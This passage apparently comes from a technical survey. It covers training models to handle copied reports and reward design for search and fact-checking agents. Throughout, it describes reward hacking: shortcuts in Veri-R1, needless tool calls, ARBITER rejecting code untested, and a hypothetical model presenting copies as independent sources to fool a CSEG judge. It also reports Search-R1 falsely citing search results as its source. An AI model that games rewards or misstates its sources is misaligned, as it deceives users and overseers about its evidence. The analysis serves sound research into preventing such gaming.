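Huang and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 families. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same families with L_task alone.

The models were then tested on 800 new families, each with something that had not appeared in training. Another 200 families tested long chains of copies, in which each copy quoted the model's own previous answer. Errors and drift are measured in log-odds, and lower is better.

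| | Qwen, L_task alone | Qwen, LQET | Phi, L_task alone | Phi, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight copies | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

LQET cut the error on new evidence by 41 percent for Qwen and 44 percent for Phi. It cut the drift by 91 percent for Qwen and 89 percent for Phi. Both the error and the drift fell in every training run. In the valve example, an upward drift of 1.01 would raise the probability from 84.8 to 93.9 percent, while a drift of 0.09 would raise it to 85.9 percent.

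However, the comparison favours LQET. None of the seven transcripts in L_task contains a copy, so training never penalised the comparison models for counting a copy as new evidence. A stricter comparison would also have trained them on the correct probabilities for transcripts with copies. Without it, the experiment shows that training on copies works, but not that LQET's special penalties are necessary.

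The average error on new evidence also combines two very different results:

| What was new in the test | Qwen, L_task alone | Qwen, LQET | Phi, L_task alone | Phi, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects and names | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Longer chains of copies | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| More complicated patterns of copying | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Wording | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
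| Starting probabilities and track records | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

In the first four rows, LQET removed 69 to 92 percent of the error. In the last row, it removed only 11 to 14 percent, and the models' probabilities became slightly less accurate overall. The models had learned to handle copies in unfamiliar settings but not to weigh unfamiliar track records.

The choice of training sources may be part of the reason. Each had made 4 to 9 correct measurements and 1 to 3 incorrect ones, so all of them were right more often than wrong. Some of the test sources were usually wrong. If a person with 4 correct and 10 incorrect measurements reports that the valve is open, the model should become less confident that it is open, but training included no examples of sources this unreliable.

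### Whether the models simply stopped updating

A model that ignored every report after the first would have no drift. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues used the two transcripts with the same author and the same reported result. The transcripts differ only in their account of where the result came from, so a model that ignores later reports would give the same answer to both.

Suppose the new measurement should raise the log-odds by 1 more than the copy does. After training with L_task alone, Qwen's answers typically differed by only 0.03 and Phi's by 0.07, so they treated a copy almost exactly like a new measurement. After LQET, the difference was 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Phi, which is still less than it should be. Qwen's typical error when a single new measurement followed the first report stayed at 0.40, so LQET had reduced the response to copies without weakening the response to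 new evidence.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the loss in a smaller study with one Qwen training run. With only L_task and L_inv, drift after eight copies was 0.10, but the error on new evidence was 0.59. Adding L_update and the transcripts it needs cut that error to 0.41. Adding L_order made little further difference except to the problem it targets. Penalising changes after copies was therefore enough to stop the drift, but the model needed other training to respond correctly to new evidence.

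In a final test, a program added the model's answer to the prompt as a report, followed by one to three simulated people repeating it, with more people when the model was confident. After three rounds with no new evidence, Qwen's average drift was 1.33 when trained with L_task alone and 0.38 when trained with LQET. Phi's was 1.10 and 0.10, respectively. The rule for how many people repeat an answer was invented, so the test does not show how strong this feedback loop is among real users.

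Ordinary software can already do this task. Huang and colleagues wrote a short program that calculated the correct answer for all 16,800 transcripts in the main tests from the prompts alone. An agent that has lineage in such a tidy form should run the program. Training a model is more useful if what it learns carries over to problems that nobody can write down so neatly.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

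Some evidence of such a carry-over comes from a different task. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one and then learned which one the user preferred. It had to work out from these choices how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time.

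*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models without special training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of training. In oracle teaching, the model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. In Bayesian teaching, it imitated a program that started with no knowledge of the user, updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommended its best guess. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after five rounds.

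| Model | No special training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program scored 81 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. After one round, the program was right only 58 percent of the time, but the models still learned more from its guesses than from the right answers.

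An example suggests why. Suppose a user first chooses a flight that is both the cheapest and the fastest, and must then choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. The oracle recommends the right flight, but nothing in the conversation shows whether the user cares more about price or speed. The Bayesian program's guess always follows from the evidence so far, so a model can learn to derive the guess from that evidence. LQET also bases its targets on the evidence so far, so its target after Ava's check is 84.8 percent even if the valve is actually closed.

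The models also improved on tasks they were not trained on. In choosing hotels, Gemma scored 37 percent without special training, 53 percent with oracle teaching and 66 percent with Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write, the scores were 54, 61 and 73 percent. With human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences, the Bayesian-taught models did better than the program that taught them.

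Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the flight models had learned. They inserted the internal pattern for a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should under Bayes' rule. The Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 77 percent on this test and the oracle-taught version 52 percent, close to chance. The Bayesian-taught model was therefore partly using an internal estimate of what the user wanted, but they concluded that it was not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

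Huang and colleagues measured only their models' outputs, so it is unclear whether the LQET models keep track of evidence roots or just discount any report described as second-hand. The models did well with unfamiliar wording, so they had not just memorised phrases.

Bayesian teaching does not train a model to discount copies, because every choice the simulated users made was new evidence. A model could master the flight task and still count Cleo's report as a second check.

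### Training a model to keep its first answer

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to ignore repetition without calculating any correct probabilities. Their remedy starts with two versions of Gemma 3 4B. The teacher is the original model, which doesn't change, and the student is a version that training can adjust. Both see two conflicting tables, and the student also sees a prompt in which one table appears twice. The loss is

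L = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repeat; student, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repeat; student, repeat)

where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first part penalises the student for changing its view of the sources when nothing is repeated. The second penalises it for letting the repeated table change its answer.

The training used 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables whose sources were newspapers and named people. Besides the contest between governments and social media users, Schuster and colleagues tested the student on a government's claim against a repeated claim with no source, again with a prompt about credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 45.9 percentage points to 9.6. But the model's original preference for governments over claims with no source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the remedy weakened a reasonable preference.

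The training target is the teacher's own answer, so this method works even when nobody knows which table is right. It also passes on the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher trusts a bad source, the student learns to trust it too.

The loss also includes no examples in which a second table is new evidence. After training, the student's response to two users with identical tables was closer to its response to a single table with two users named above it. That is an improvement if the second user copied the first, but a mistake if both made their own observations. The experiment cannot show whether the student would distinguish these cases, a problem that LQET's third penalty and matched transcripts are meant to address.

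Training also reduces the effect of copies on a model's answers without fully removing it. If a program instead deletes exact copies before the model reads anything, as Liu and colleagues propose, those copies have no effect, because the model receives the same input with or without them. This is true for any model, but reworded copies that the program fails to recognise can still affect the answers.

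### What the trained models have not had to do

LQET's prompts label which reports are copies, and the labels are always correct. On the web, an agent would have to infer this, and the word-matching detector that Metales and colleagues built missed every model-written rewrite. An LQET model will count evidence twice if the agent labels a copy as a new observation, and will discard evidence if the agent labels a new observation as a copy. Huang and colleagues describe both risks but did not test how much harm wrong or missing labels would do.

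A model that relies on such statements could also be easy to deceive. LQET rewards the model for responding strongly to a report whose author "independently ran a new position check." A spammer can put that claim in every copy, and the training would not teach the model to doubt it.

Some models misread accurate accounts of where a report came from. When Jiao and colleagues asked twelve models to label reports as first-hand or relayed, four made no mistakes, but five labelled some relayed reports as first-hand. GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 41 of 60 relayed reports this way, even after the researchers spelled out the chain of sources.

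LQET also treats every report as either a copy or a new observation. In Shao and colleagues' two-level model, a report can fall between the two, because a second agreeing story can add some evidence, though less than an independent report would. An AI model trained to ignore anything that comes from an earlier announcement would miss that evidence.

Both models trained with LQET are small, and it is unclear how much the training would help larger ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact probabilities in Shao and colleagues' puzzles without this training. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from a prompt, although it concluded that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. Larger models may need more help with recognising copies in ordinary text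 than with the calculation.

The training included no search tool, no web pages and no primary source to open. An LQET model might give the nine swimming-pool pages the right weight if somebody told it that they all copied the newsletter. But it would still answer 38 percent, because its training never taught it to look for the register.

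## Rewarding the checking as well as the answer

Whether a search agent learns to look for the register depends on what its training rewards.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, illustrate the problem with four trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the question, the pages found and the answer. All four give the right answer to a question, 1945, but they use different evidence:

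- A cites two pages with separate evidence roots.
- B cites three pages that share one evidence root.
- C found pages that contradict one another and ignores the conflict.
- D cites a page that contradicts the answer as if it supported it.

An outcome reward is 1 for all four.

### What equal rewards do in training

Most of the methods in this section use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe along with its rivals. The model makes several attempts at the same question, often eight. A program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

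advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group consists of A, B, C and D, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If a fifth attempt gives a wrong answer, the four right ones each get an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. Training then reinforces B's citing of three copies as strongly as A's citing of independent sources.

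A process reward can separate the four attempts, but somebody first has to decide what good checking is and how a program can measure it.

### Finding all of the evidence

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to judge claims against a fixed collection of documents. The model can search up to three times. It then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the passages that justify the label. Annotators had already marked the right passages, so a program could calculate

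reward = 2w (if the label is right) + overlap + 1 (if the format is right)

The overlap is the number of passages in both the model's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number in either. The weight w is 1 if the model found all the marked passages, 0.5 if it found more than half and 0 otherwise. Here are the rewards for a correct "supported" label when the annotators marked four passages:

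| Passages the model cites | w | Overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Three of the four | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All four and 16 irrelevant ones | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the model guessed the correct label from a quarter of the evidence and received no reward for that label. The last row shows a weakness in the scoring, which penalizes citing 16 useless passages less than missing one good one.

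Without the weight, a Qwen model began to find the complete evidence much less often after about 60 training steps, even though the overlap still earned a reward. He and colleagues concluded that the model had found a shortcut. It later recovered somewhat but never caught up with the model trained with the weight.

With the full reward, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved on all five test sets. On FEVER, the share of claims for which it got both the label and the evidence right rose from 19 to 49 percent. On FEVEROUS, which has more complicated claims, it rose from 17 to 29 percent.

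The weight doesn't apply when the right label is "not enough information", because there may be no passage to find. A model that has found nothing can therefore earn points for that label but not for guessing "supported" or "refuted". On a set of scientific claims, the trained Qwen model succeeded on 90 percent of the claims that lacked enough information, up from 64. It succeeded on only 11 percent of the supported claims and 15 percent of the refuted ones, up from 2 and 3. More than half of the overall gain on that set came from claims where the test didn't require the model to find all the evidence.

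### Rewarding each stage of a fact-check

A reward given only at the end of a long search doesn't show which step helped. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) present ProFact, which rewards a model at three stages as it splits a claim into questions, searches for answers and gives a verdict. They trained and tested the model on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real fact-checks. It earns up to 1 point for questions worded like the annotators', up to 1 for questions and answers worded like theirs, and 1 for the right verdict.

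They also trained each model with the verdict reward alone. The table gives percentages of the benchmark's development claims. The AVeriTeC score counts a verdict only if the evidence was also adequate.

| Model | Right verdicts, verdict reward only | Right verdicts, all three rewards | AVeriTeC score, verdict reward only | AVeriTeC score, all three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6 | 68.8 | 34.4 | 47.8 |
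| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.2 | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 69.6 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 70.3 | 35.4 | 46.4 |

The AVeriTeC scores rose by 7 to 17 points, but the real improvement is smaller. The two extra rewards use the same measure of wording similarity that the benchmark uses to judge evidence, and that measure barely matched people's ratings in the 2024 contest. The models averaged 0.26 to 0.28 on it without the extra rewards and 0.30 to 0.31 with them, so a small change in wording could move many claims past the threshold of 0.25.

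The 4-to-7-point rise in correct verdicts is better evidence that the process rewards helped. Models trained on verdicts alone beat a program that always answers "refuted" by only 2 to 5 points, while those trained with all three rewards beat it by 8 or 9.

Extra questions could also raise a model's reward but never lower it, because the formula divides by the number of questions the annotators wrote. Yang and colleagues allowed at most five questions in their tests, which limits how much a model can gain this way.

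### Naming the source of an answer

An agent can search and then ignore what it finds. In one test, Search-R1, an agent trained to give correct answers, was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. None of the three documents it retrieved gave the place, but it wrote that it knew from the search results that the answer was Paris. Paris is correct, so a reward based only on the final answer would have encouraged the false statement about the source.

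Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, call this evidence fabrication. In their method, each search returns two lists, one of documents from the search engine and one of facts the same model recalls when it sees only the search query. Before answering, the agent must write "internal" or "external" to show which list it used. It earns 1 point for a right answer, 0.2 for following the format and 0.1 if the answer matches the list it named.

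| Method | Fabrication in all answers | Fabrication in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.1% | 7.6% |
| SOAR without the reward for naming the source | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| SOAR | 4.1% | 1.3% |

Separating the two lists accounts for over three-quarters of the fall in fabrication. But part of that fall may come from how the researchers counted. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether an agent's reasoning relied on the information it had received, and in SOAR that information includes the model's own recollections. So an answer from memory could count as grounded in SOAR but fabricated in Search-R1. The smaller fall from 6.8 to 4.1 percent doesn't have this problem, because both versions used the two lists. People checked 200 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 197.

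SOAR also made the agents more accurate. On four sets of questions that require several facts, average accuracy was 29 percent for Search-R1, 32 percent with the two lists, and 33 percent with both the lists and the reward.

The reward makes an agent more honest about where it got an answer, which a user needs to know, but the reward does not depend on whether the source is right. An agent that reads the ten swimming-pool pages, answers 38 percent and writes "external" would earn the full 0.1.

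### Six layers of evidence

Other researchers reward citations more directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines an outcome reward with a score for whether an agent's citations support its reasoning and connect to one another. But all three of B's citations support 1945, so a score for support would be the same whether they were copies or independent reports.

Zhao and colleagues designed *Cross-Source Evidence Grounding* (CSEG) to make that distinction. A language model judge reads the question, all the retrieved pages and the answer, then works through six layers and stops at the first one the answer fails.

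| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a real, relevant page for its main claim |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim |
| 3 | Cite support from at least two evidence roots |
| 4 | Not overlook a conflict between the pages |
| 5 | If the pages agree, claim neither more nor less than they do. If they conflict, say which source takes which position |
| 6 | If the pages conflict, weigh them by authority, date and consistency |

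The answer's label is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passed every layer that applied. When the pages agree, the judge stops after layer 5.

For layer 3, the judge has to group the cited pages by root, meaning the original source of their support. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on one press release share a root. Several queries of one dataset also share a root. Two reporters who separately interview witnesses to the same event count as two roots. A page with the phrase "multiple outlets report" doesn't add a root.

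A program converts the label to a reward of (label − 1)/6. If A passes every layer, B fails at layer 3, and C and D fail at layer 4, their rewards are 1, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5. Under GRPO their advantages are 1.67, −1, −0.33 and −0.33, so the model now becomes more likely to do what A did and less likely to cite copies.

Zhao and colleagues applied the layers to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Yuanbao's own automatic checks had already passed all of them as correct.

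| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages, but one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Missed a conflict | 32 | 12.5% |
| Failed at layer 5 or 6 | 27 | 10.5% |
| Passed | 85 | 33.2% |

Of the 229 answers that cited at least two supporting sources, 37 percent had only one evidence root. A developer who graded only the answers would have rewarded corroboration by repetition in those answers. The answers were mostly in Chinese and came from one service, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

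### Training a judge to trace evidence roots

This kind of reward needs an accurate, efficient judge, because the judge has to grade every attempt. Real answers were poor training data for such a judge because few of them reached the last layers, so Zhao and colleagues made their own examples. They started with real questions and the pages retrieved for them, added pages where they needed a conflict or another root, and rewrote each answer to pass or to fail at a chosen layer.

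In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, length and clean text identified 90 percent of the added pages with no false positives. A judge could have learned to predict the labels by spotting these pages instead of tracing where the evidence came from. After the researchers matched the style of each added page to the pages around it, the rule found none.

The resulting benchmark, CSEG-Bench, has 1,160 trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro first confirmed that each answer failed or passed where the researchers intended. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then judged the examples independently, and human experts decided which to keep. The experts also removed 226 easy examples that almost every system got right. At least two AI judges agreed on 692 of the remaining examples, and only one supported the other 468.

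Zhao and colleagues trained small judges on examples separate from the benchmark. Qwen3-4B gave the exact label for 38 percent of the benchmark before training and 84 percent afterwards. The much larger GLM-5.3-Flash reached 87 percent without this training, but it wrote more than six times as much text for each judgment. The extra text adds up, because a single training run for a search agent required about 300,000 judgments.

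### What improved and what did not

The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3-8B, using the trained judge's labels as the only reward, with no separate reward for correct answers. The model received each question with a fixed set of pages and wrote only the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled its answers to 512 questions before and after 200 steps of training, and the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

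| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one supporting source) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (one evidence root) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (missed a conflict) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 (passed) | 25 | 50 |

Much of the gain came from learning to cite at all. Before training, answers with a valid citation had an average label of 3.88. If that average had stayed the same while the number of uncited answers fell from 186 to 20, the overall average would have risen to 3.77, and that rise would account for about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest came from better use of evidence, as the average for answers with a valid citation rose to 4.32.

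The number of answers with only one evidence root rose from 123 to 172 because many more answers reached layer 3. Among those that reached it, the share that failed fell from 43 to 35 percent. So the training reduced false corroboration, but by much less than you would expect from the jump in the average label. Because the search was frozen, the model could not look for a second root if the pages didn't contain one.

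The study doesn't show whether the answers became more or less accurate. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the model used its evidence better, and they recommend combining CSEG with a check of the answer.

### Scores above the honest ceiling

If every page that supports an answer has the same evidence root, no truthful answer can rate above layer 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the *honest ceiling*. A label of 4 or more on such a question means either that the judge missed the shared root or that the model has learned to present copies as independent evidence.

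The swimming-pool pages show how a model could do that without inventing anything. An answer that cites the newsletter and one of the two pages that give no source might appear to have two independent sources. By trying different combinations of citations in training, a model could learn that this one gets more reward, even if its reasoning never mentions deception.

GRPO would strongly reinforce such a find. Suppose a question has an honest ceiling of 3 and the model makes eight attempts. The judge correctly gives seven of them a 3 but wrongly gives the eighth a 7, the label for a fully supported answer. The eighth attempt's advantage is then 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. This one error makes the model more likely to cite the copies that way again, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the error. The trained judge was good but not perfect at layer 3, scoring 0.89 on the benchmark,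 where 1 means no errors.

The remedy is to count how often answers exceed the ceiling before and after training. Zhao and colleagues describe dividing the test questions in this way, but they do not report the count in their results or appendix. The count matters because the number of answers with a label of 4 or more nearly doubled, from 161 to 316. The 155 extra answers may all rest on independent sources, or some may rest on copies that the judge failed to recognise.

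Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for the final scores gives some protection, since a model that had only learned the small judge's quirks should not have scored well with a different one. But Gemini followed the same layer-by-layer instructions and had already helped to screen the benchmark examples, so the two judges could make the same mistakes.

### When one good source scores below ten copies

CSEG's written rules can also reward a careful check less than a careless one. The agent that counts the swimming-pool pages cites ten pages with one root, so it fails at layer 3. The agent that recounts the register and cites only the register has only one supporting source, so it fails at layer 2. The first agent gets a reward of 0.33 for repeating the newsletter, while the second gets 0.17 for finding the newsletter's mistake. Querying the register again would not help, because queries of one dataset share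 a root.

Adding an outcome reward of 1 for the right answer would fix this case, because the recount would earn 1.17 and the copied figure 0.33. But if the newsletter had counted correctly, the copied figure would earn 1.33, and an agent that cited only its own recount would still earn 1.17. The recounting agent could match the higher score by also citing the newsletter, but it would earn nothing extra for the recount.

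This follows because CSEG measures how an answer relates to the pages the agent has. It treats a second root as necessary support, although one good recount can support an answer as well as several independent reports.

### Searching for the sake of the reward

Simpler rewards for checking are easier to game. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a search agent a positive reward only if it makes at least two successful tool calls. This stops the agent from answering purely from memory, but the agent could still satisfy the rule with two pointless searches.

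*OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to judge long answers, rewards tool use only when the final judgment is right. The models searched too much when they were rewarded for tool use even if the judgment was wrong, and too little when they were rewarded for the judgment alone. *OpenFC* (2026), a method for training fact-checking agents, limits the risk of excessive tool use by capping the reward for it at 0.15, compared with up to 1 for the outcome.

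A small reward for checking is safer if agents can fake the checking, but it also gives them less reason to check. *SEVA* (2026) uses a large one to train a model to verify whether sources support statements. The right label contributes only 15 percent of the basic reward, while matching the text to its evidence and judging each step contribute 30 percent each. Its designers worried that if the label dominated the reward, the model would guess it and write incoherent reasoning around the guess. The label's correctness also determines whether the model's stated confidence earns a bonus or a penalty, so it matters somewhat more than 15 percent suggests.

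Adding more parts to a reward may not close the gaps. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each new part gives the model something else to exploit. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared ways of training search agents under the same conditions and found that rewarding intermediate steps could improve one aspect of searching while making another worse. It also found that giving the agents a more complete document collection helped more than changing the training algorithm.

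### Rewarding proof that a task is done

In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) reward agents for checking their own work. Their agents carry out tasks on a simulated Android phone, such as recording an expense, and must then prove that they succeeded. An agent can take extra steps just to produce better proof. Someone who clicks "Add extension" in a web browser, for example, sees only that a box has closed, but can check whether the installation worked by looking for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

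The agent submits a few records of its actions and what the phone displayed in response. It earns 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the evidence proves the task complete. Several rules make cheating harder:

- The agent chooses records by number, so it can't rewrite them.
- The judge, DeepSeek-R1, must assume that anything the evidence does not show did not happen.
- The judge examines the evidence three times, and the agent succeeds only if at least two of the verdicts are favourable.
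- Submitting too many records lowers the reward, because a mass of material could confuse the judge.

Qwen3-8B completed 10 percent of 138 test tasks with instructions alone. Ordinary training on examples raised this to 20 percent, training on examples that included proof raised it to 27 percent, and practice with the reward raised it to 36 percent. Proof was not the only difference between these steps, and Cai and colleagues did not run the same practice with a reward for task completion alone. The results show that agents can learn well from a judge that sees only the evidence they select, but they do not show how much the search for proof contributed.

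The agents checked the phone's own record of what happened, which is similar to opening a primary source. But each agent was checking its own action, and nobody had published a competing account of it. On the web, an agent that selects its own evidence could leave out a page that contradicts its answer. CSEG guards against this at layer 4, where the judge looks for conflicts among all the retrieved pages, including those the agent didn't cite.

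### Rewarding a counterexample

At least one method rewards a model for running code. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model called ARBITER to judge whether a computer program solves a problem correctly. 85 percent of the programs in the training set were incorrect, so when the reward depended only on the verdict, the model could increase its reward by rejecting most programs without testing them. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent.

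The designers therefore gave little reward for correctly rejecting a program unless the model also produced a counterexample, an input for which the program gives a wrong result. The counterexample had to work when the system ran it, and a written explanation of the fault earned nothing by itself. Under a reward like this, a model would earn little for merely calling the faulty income program wrong, and more for submitting the two incomes and one refusal that expose the mistake.

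A counterexample is hard to fake because running it shows whether it works, regardless of the model's explanation. Many claims on the web can't be tested this way. For those that follow from public data, a recount could serve the same purpose if the training system itself ran the agent's code on the data and compared the result with a trusted one.

### A reward for opening the register

The rewards in Veri-R1, ProFact and SOAR do not depend on whether a page is the primary source or repeats it. CSEG comes closer, because its sixth layer ranks official documents above news reports and blogs, but that layer applies only when the sources conflict and the answer has passed the first five. The tools needed to check for primary sources already exist. *STAMP* (2026), for example, trains agents that search the live web with one tool and open pages with another.

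A reward for just opening the register would have the same weakness as a reward for two tool calls, since the agent could open it and still repeat the newsletter's figure. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) suggests a better approach, which rewards citations but also alters some of the evidence and bases part of the reward on how the agent responds. An agent that cites a source without using it will not react when the source's contents change.

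Developers could apply the same idea to their training questions by building private webs like the one for testing agents and making the pages wrong for half of the questions instead of one in twenty. An agent that counts pages would then earn an average outcome reward of 0.50, while one whose recounts are right 95 percent of the time would still earn 0.95.

An ordinary outcome reward would then favour checking, without needing a judge that the agent could fool. The developers would have to keep the pages accurate in the other half, or the agent could learn to distrust any widely repeated figure. They would also have to vary the subjects and kinds of data enough that the agent learned to look for primary sources in general, instead of just learning to open whatever file resembled a register.
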